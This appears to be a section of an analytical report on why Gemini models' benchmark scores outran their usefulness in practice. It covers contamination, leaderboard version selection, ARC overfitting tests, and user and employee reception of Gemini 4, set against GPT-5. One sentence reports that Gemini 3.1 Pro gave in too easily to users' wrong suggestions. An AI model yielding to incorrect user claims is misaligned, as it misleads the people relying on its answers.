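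Contamination could therefore have raised Gemini's score, but it probably didn't raise it relative to Claude's, since Anthropic's models had seen some of the answers too. Contamination also doesn't explain the improvement over Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI found leaked material much less often in SWE-Bench Pro than in the older benchmark, and none of the models could recite a complete fix from it. Gemini 3.1 Pro cut its failures by almost the same share on both benchmarks, but it should have improved more on the older one if it had mainly memorised more answers.

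### Choosing the best version

In a well-known case, Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to the Arena leaderboard. This version was tuned for conversation and differed from the one people could download. In April 2025, Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had reached second place. When Arena tested the public version, it ranked around 32nd. Arena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it tightened its own rules.

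Later that month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Arena before the Llama 4 release. They argued that private testing and unequal access to Arena's data favoured large companies. Arena disputed parts of the analysis and replied that developers couldn't publish only their best private score, because Arena listed only the models they released.

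Nothing similar has come to light about Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ARC Prize Foundation, Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI tested the model themselves and also found it among the best. Google may have compared many internal versions before choosing one, as developers normally do, but there is no public record of how it chose. If it chose a version to please Arena's voters, it gained very little, since they could hardly tell the new model from Gemini 3 Pro.

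### Leads on new and hidden questions

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on other tests are the best evidence against the broadest version of the charge. It placed first on CritPt, whose problems are unpublished. Mowshowitz also reported that it led Opus 4.6 by 3.6 points on LiveBench, which regularly adds new questions to limit contamination.

APEX-Agents appeared only a month before Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Google would have had little time to train on its tasks. Gemini 3 Flash's early lead also suggests that Google's models were good at this work before the tasks were public. Gemini 3.1 Pro then completed five tasks that no earlier model had managed.

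Even if a test's questions are new, a model could have practised on similar ones, and that practice may benefit users. A model that has practised thousands of difficult physics problems may be more useful to a physicist. People don't need to solve ARC's coloured-grid puzzles at work, so practice on them is valuable only if the skill carries over to other tasks.

### Telling overfitting from uneven ability

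Researchers need new tasks of the same kind as the old ones to distinguish overfitting from real but uneven ability. For *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) wrote 50 such puzzles by hand. They estimated that these were harder than ARC-AGI-1 and easier than ARC-AGI-2, and kept only puzzles that at least one colleague could solve. The table shows how often each model produced the correct grid.

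| Model | Public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | New puzzles | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 45.0% | 44.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 64.0% | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 31.0% | 53.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 24.0% | 48.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 17.0% | 46.4 |

Every model should do worse on harder puzzles, so the drop alone proves nothing. The useful figure is how much further Gemini fell than a rival:

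excess drop = Gemini's drop − rival's drop

Gemini's score dropped 20.5 points more than Opus 4.6's and 9.1 points less than GPT-5.4's. If Gemini was overfitted to the public puzzles, GPT-5.4 was probably at least as overfitted. Opus seems to have generalized better to new puzzles, although it was reportedly trained on the public ones too.

Even the difference from Opus is uncertain. With only 50 new puzzles and two runs, chance could move it by 14 to 20 points either way. The comparison was also uneven, because Gemini ran at its low thinking level and Opus used about twice as many tokens on the new puzzles. These scores can't be compared directly with the 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, because Gemini used the high level there and could submit two answers per puzzle.

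Beger and colleagues also tested whether the models could use the rules in other ways. A model had to write a program that applied the rule, judge whether five examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid. Gemini passed all five tests on 58.2% of the public puzzles, compared with 46.6% for GPT-5.4 and 37.6% for Opus, so it had learned more than the answers to the puzzles.

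On the new puzzles, Gemini passed all five tests 4% of the time, GPT-5.4 6% and Opus 8%. These are only a handful of successes, too few to rank the models. But Gemini no longer had the large lead it held on the public puzzles, which is what practice on familiar kinds of rules would produce. Another possible explanation is that the new puzzles were too hard for any model to show much of an advantage.

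A fairer experiment would test Gemini and its rivals on several hundred new puzzles, with the same token budget for each model and Gemini at its default thinking level. Each puzzle would appear in both digits and symbols, as would an unrelated grid task used as a control. If Gemini was overfitted, its score should fall more than its rivals' scores on the new puzzles, and switching to symbols should lower its score more on ARC puzzles than on the control task. If its ability is real but uneven, it should keep its lead after both changes and still do poorly on documents.

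The researchers could also hide the same kind of rule in an everyday task, for example by showing the model three messy spreadsheets with their corrected versions and asking it to correct a fourth in the same way. If the model can infer the rule from coloured squares but not from spreadsheets, it has learned something about ARC puzzles that doesn't help an office worker.

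## Did the same gap appear with other models?

Yes, the same gap appeared with other models, most clearly with Google's next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon. In September 2026 it matched OpenAI's best model on a leading index, but some Google employees told Bloomberg that it disappointed them in real programming. In independent tests, it was poor at presenting office work, a weakness that 3.1 Pro probably shared. By mid-November, two further Gemini models had greatly reduced the problem. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-5 in 2025, though mostly for other reasons.

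### The warmer welcome for Gemini 3 Pro

People liked Gemini 3 Pro much more in November 2025 than they liked its successor three months later. The Chinese financial journalist 鲍 recalled in *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑* that Gemini 3 Pro won wide praise and that many people saw it as a turning point for Google. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, wrote after using it for two hours that he was not going back to ChatGPT.

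The praise came with reservations. Mowshowitz titled his review *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, which fits the later finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave in too easily to users' wrong suggestions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro on nearly every test but got a cooler reception. Arena's blind voters could hardly tell the two models apart, at least in short chats, so the cooler reception probably had less to do with the answers than with what people compared them to. 财联社 reported in *谷歌AI急了！从创始人下场督战到DeepMind大洗牌，Gemini能否实现突围？* (2026) that Gemini overtook its rivals only briefly in November before OpenAI and Anthropic released new versions. A programmer who tried 3.1 Pro in February could compare it with Claude Opus 4.6, which didn't exist when Gemini 3 Pro came out.

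### Worry about coding at Google

Gemini 3.1 Pro still had excellent scores when Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* reported on 21 April 2026 that Google's leaders were anxious about falling behind in AI coding tools, because Anthropic and others offered businesses more effective and popular ones. Google was trying to combine some of its separate coding projects.

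That same month, Gemini 3.1 Pro shared first place on the Artificial Analysis index with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026). The model still matched its newest rivals on that index, so its age can't explain the concern. But Bloomberg was describing Google's tools as well as its model, and programmers can leave because a company's products are confusing or hard to use.

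By the summer, age had become a much better explanation for criticism of 3.1 Pro. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, judged in June that the model was "very clearly lagging". By then it also trailed on benchmarks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had overtaken it even on ARC-AGI-2. A model has a gap between scores and use only if people find it less useful than its scores would predict. Mollick's verdict was in line with the scores, so it is evidence that Google needed a new model but little evidence of a gap.

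### Gemini 3.5 Flash and the abandoned 3.5 Pro

Google had planned to release that new model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June. The model had fallen short of internal goals for coding, according to The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*, which summarised a Bloomberg report citing ten current and former employees. Google changed its training data to improve the coding, but one of those people called the results disappointing.

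The model missed three release deadlines, according to Fortune (2026), and Google eventually dropped it. Three Google DeepMind engineers told Fortune that the company had failed to give AI coding enough priority. The sources in 财联社's August report blamed a shortage of computing power and disagreements among Gemini's leaders for leaving coding short of resources. One DeepMind employee who had worked on training told Axios that Google did not make agentic programming a priority while it was hurrying to protect its search business from ChatGPT, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌旗舰大模型难产背后：军方合作引员工不满，内部感叹“已落后* (2026).

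Google's tests of 3.5 Pro showed the kind of weakness that users had complained about in 3.1 Pro, so good scores did not hide a bad model in this case. Google evidently had tests that could detect poor coding, and it held the model back when the results were bad.

These accounts also help explain 3.1 Pro. If coding had long lacked people and computing power, Google could have produced a model that was excellent at puzzles and science but mediocre at long programming jobs, even without training it for particular benchmarks. However, the employees were anonymous, and some were describing a company they had left. Anyone who wanted more for coding would also be inclined to blame the delay on a shortage of resources.

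Google released smaller models in the meantime, and opinions were divided. The design company Figma praised Gemini 3.5 Flash for its balance of speed and quality, according to Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro*. Platzi, an education company, found Flash slower and more expensive than earlier versions and less capable than competing models. Both companies may have been right about their own work, since a design tool and an online school have different needs.

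Another group of small models drew "mixed reactions" in July, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). No Gemini model was then among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. But Google had no recent flagship to offer, so this ranking too reflects the age of its models as well as their quality.

### Employees' doubts about Gemini 4

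On 30 September, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners and announced leading scores on several benchmarks. Bloomberg reported the same day that some employees were sceptical. According to Schoon's summary in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (2026), they complained that real-world performance didn't always match the benchmark scores.

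Bloomberg's sources, who had direct knowledge of the work, said the model did well on widely used benchmarks but less well on employees' actual work, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌终于推出旗舰AI模型 但实战性能却遭员工质疑* (2026). They said it had trouble with some programming tasks, and one singled out front-end design, which determines how a website or app looks and responds to the user. Two people familiar with the model thought it showed signs of benchmaxxing. But another source praised its work with several kinds of media, such as extracting information from video.

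Google said it was inaccurate to claim that Gemini 4 performed poorly in areas such as coding. It cited remarks that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, had made at a conference the week before, when he expressed complete trust in the team and said that Google was definitely at the frontier. Those remarks contain no evidence about the coding tasks in question.

An employee familiar with the model's development answered the criticism more directly, saying there was broad agreement inside Google that Gemini 4 was a frontier model, that the company had tested it rigorously, and that it did not do badly on messy, real programming tasks. Some other employees thought it had caught up with its rivals, while others thought that Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra were improving faster and that Gemini 4 would trail them in some areas even at its best.

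Bloomberg also quoted Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, which supplies AI developers with human-made training data. Chen compared a high benchmark score to a parent announcing that their child did very well on the SAT, the American university entrance test. He said a high SAT score doesn't translate into real-world performance. The comparison fits a narrow benchmark but goes too far as a general rule. An exam can be a useful guide to ability even if it doesn't measure diligence and good judgement, and benchmark scores do separate good models from bad ones. Chen's company also benefits if developers rely less on standard benchmarks and more on human judgement.

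The employees' reports deserve some weight because they had used the model for real work before the public could form an opinion of it. But nobody outside Bloomberg knows how many employees complained, which tasks they tried or whether they used the final version. They had also just watched 3.5 Pro fail, which could have made them quick to notice similar faults.

A few days later, Nacer (2026) noted in *Gemini 4 Argon relance le débat sur la fiabilité des benchmarks* that an evaluation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had also raised questions about Argon's behaviour in real situations.

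### The same weakness in office work

Argon's overall scores in independent testing were excellent. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) placed it level with GPT-6 Astra, at 53 points on an index where Gemini 3.1 Pro then had 30. In Google's own table, Argon led outright in 13 of 19 rows, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an automated check of Google's announcement. Google had listed a similar share of leads for 3.1 Pro, 11 in 18 comparisons.

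Argon did far better on long jobs than its predecessor. On Terminal-Bench 4, a newer and harder version of the command-line test, it scored 57%, compared with about 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for Claude Opus 5.5. The improvement was in agentic work, which Artificial Analysis described as historically a weaker area for Gemini models. The scores also give little support to the idea that Argon was far behind its rivals at programming in general, though a benchmark can't settle whether benchmarks overstate the model's ability.

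Argon showed the same gap on AA-Briefcase, the company's test of office work. It met 65% of the graders' requirements, the highest share the company had recorded, but its rating for presentation was only 1308, compared with 1576 for the quality of its analysis. APEX-Agents and GDPval-AA had together suggested the same pattern for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The evidence from AA-Briefcase is stronger because it measures analysis and presentation on the same tasks and in the same harness.

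This could also explain the employees' complaint. A person who opens an ugly slide deck or a badly laid-out website notices the fault immediately, but someone checking the same work against a list of requirements could give it a high mark.

Argon was clearly better than 3.1 Pro at avoiding wrong answers, which users care about. When it couldn't answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer only 15% of the time, compared with 50% for 3.1 Pro. It answered slightly fewer questions correctly, 50% instead of 55%, but it would still give only between seven and eight wrong answers per 100 questions, about a third as many as 3.1 Pro.

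### Users' verdicts on Argon

Many people had formed opinions of Argon before they could use it. GYIBB's *Gemini 4 Argon Review (2026)*, a summary of online comments, classed 25% of 77 comments as positive and 35% as negative. The site last updated its figures on 4 October, when only selected users had access. The review listed a reputation for a gap between benchmarks and reality as one of the model's drawbacks, and quoted the view that Google's models were "good at benchmarks but kinda slop in practice".

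Most of the commenters had probably never tried Argon, so their comments are poor evidence about it. They are better evidence that Gemini had gained a reputation, which may have influenced later complaints.

Google released Gemini 4 Argon to developers and businesses worldwide on 13 October, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). TechRadar's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon just landed in the Gemini model picker* described the new model as "incredibly smart, but it might not affect you much", which could also have applied to 3.1 Pro. Improvements in difficult science or programming make little difference to someone who uses the app for recipes and emails, so this reaction doesn't necessarily mean the model is at fault.

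### How Carbon and Neon changed the picture

Google released its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October, again to selected users first. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave it 59 points on a revised version of the index, ahead of every other model. It scored highest on four of the index's nine tests, but it didn't lead in coding or office work.

Carbon's presentation rating on AA-Briefcase was 293 points higher than Argon's. Under the Elo formula, a judge should prefer Carbon's presentation about 84% of the time. Carbon's overall rating on the test rose by 126 points to 1609, still behind Grok 4.7, Muse Wonder and Kimi K3.1 Pro. So a buyer who chose the top model on the index would still have got worse office work than several lower-ranked models could produce.

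People's votes on websites showed a similar difference. 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon 登顶全球智能指数榜首*, reported that Carbon came fourth with 1,769 points on WebDev Arena, where visitors compare sites the models built. This was 89 points more than the previous Gemini model, enough to win about 63% of votes between the two. If that model was Argon, the result offers some support to the employee who had called its front-end design weak, but it doesn't prove the employee right, since a good model can still have a better successor.

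Early users noticed the improvement. 虎嗅网 quoted one who thought Carbon was so much stronger than Argon that Google should have skipped Argon. But developers also complained that Carbon generated text two to four times more slowly, and that finance and tax tasks took more than twice as long. The index doesn't penalize slow responses, so Carbon could rank first and still frustrate users who need answers quickly.

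Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon took an average of about 21 minutes per task, compared with 36 for Carbon. The model scored 61 on the index, placing third, and its AA-Briefcase rating was 1700.

Neon also did well at programming in Google's software. On the company's index of coding agents, it scored 59 in Antigravity's command-line tool, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 each scored 58 in Claude Code. Neon cost $6.86 per task, a little over half as much as Opus. Gemini 3.1 Pro had gained almost nothing from Google's command-line tool, but by November Gemini worked about as well in Google's product as Claude did in Anthropic's.

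Some early reviews agreed with these scores. In *Gemini 4 Neon is a great model*, the developer Copes (2026) reported that Neon answered everything correctly in a few small tests of his own, though it used a lot of reasoning on short tasks. He also discussed harder trials by another developer, Theo, on real code repositories. These included investigating a slow server and diagnosing a bug in T3 Code, the programming tool in which the model was running. Long, practical jobs like these had drawn complaints about 3.1 Pro. Copes still listed some of Neon's shortcomings, and one enthusiastic developer can't represent everyone who uses the model.

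Neon's speed may also have affected how much people liked it. *Gemini 4 Neon shows how speed skews arena scores* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an analysis of Agent Duel, a leaderboard based on blind votes between agents. The analysis found that speed influenced votes nearly as much as ability did, largely because people often voted before both answers were finished. Taking speed into account, it projected a rating of 1,066 for Neon, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 1,078, so Neon would win about 48% of votes between them.

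The 1,066 is a prediction, not a count of votes for Neon. The finding about speed is still useful because it means that people can prefer a model partly because they don't have to wait for it. If voters elsewhere behave the same way, as they may, slow models such as Carbon would get fewer votes than their answers deserve. Gemini 3.1 Pro took a long time to begin its replies, which could have hurt it in the same way.

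Google's models haven't caught up on every benchmark. On the current version of GDPval-AA, Carbon trails Claude Opus 5.5 by 133 points, which corresponds to winning about 32% of pairings. The gap is much smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro's was in February, even allowing for changes to the test since then.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4o

The same gap appeared with OpenAI's GPT-5. When OpenAI released the model on 7 August 2025, it reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 30.8% for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Many users were furious. They found GPT-5 cold and wanted GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days.

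Many people therefore preferred GPT-4o even though GPT-5 scored higher. Yet GPT-5 also came first in Arena's text votes at its launch, where voters didn't know which model had written each answer. The angriest users had lost a familiar personality that they had talked to for months, and a single comparison doesn't measure that loss. IvanyaV's complaint about the "soul" of Gemini 3.1 Pro was similar, although far fewer people made it.

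A product fault made the reaction to GPT-5 worse. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 relied on a router, software that chooses whether a faster or slower version of the model answers each request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the router had broken on launch day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Google's overloaded servers similarly worsened the reaction to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The protests also made the demand for GPT-4o look larger than it was, since a small group that cares a great deal can dominate an online discussion. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates how many people preferred GPT-4o, because free users could no longer choose it.

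Tone and a broken router don't explain all of the difference. METR's study of AI-written code showed that GPT-5 also produced correct results that people didn't want to keep, a version of the problem programmers later described in Gemini.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is a less useful comparison because the version that won so many votes on Arena differed from the one people could download.

### Equal scores, different results in use

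Other models' scores matched users' preferences well. GPT-5.4 shared first place with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index in April, but it did far better than Gemini in Arena's June ranking of agents in real sessions. The two models were therefore not equally useful for long jobs. GPT-5.4 did about as well as its index score would suggest, while Gemini did worse.

The comparison also casts doubt on two explanations for Gemini's disappointing result. In the controlled tests, GPT-5.4 made far more unnecessary changes to code than Gemini did and solved fewer of the software tasks that required asking for missing information. If either fault were the main reason people disliked working with Gemini, they should have disliked GPT-5.4 even more. Gemini's trouble must have come mostly from something else, such as clumsy tool use, giving in to bad suggestions or failing at routine steps.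 The index and the agent ranking may have used different reasoning settings for GPT-5.4, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with users than its index score predicted. It was behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on the index in February but ahead of it in the June agent ranking. GDPval-AA was a better predictor of how the models would rank on long jobs. Among Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it got only the order of the two Claude models wrong.
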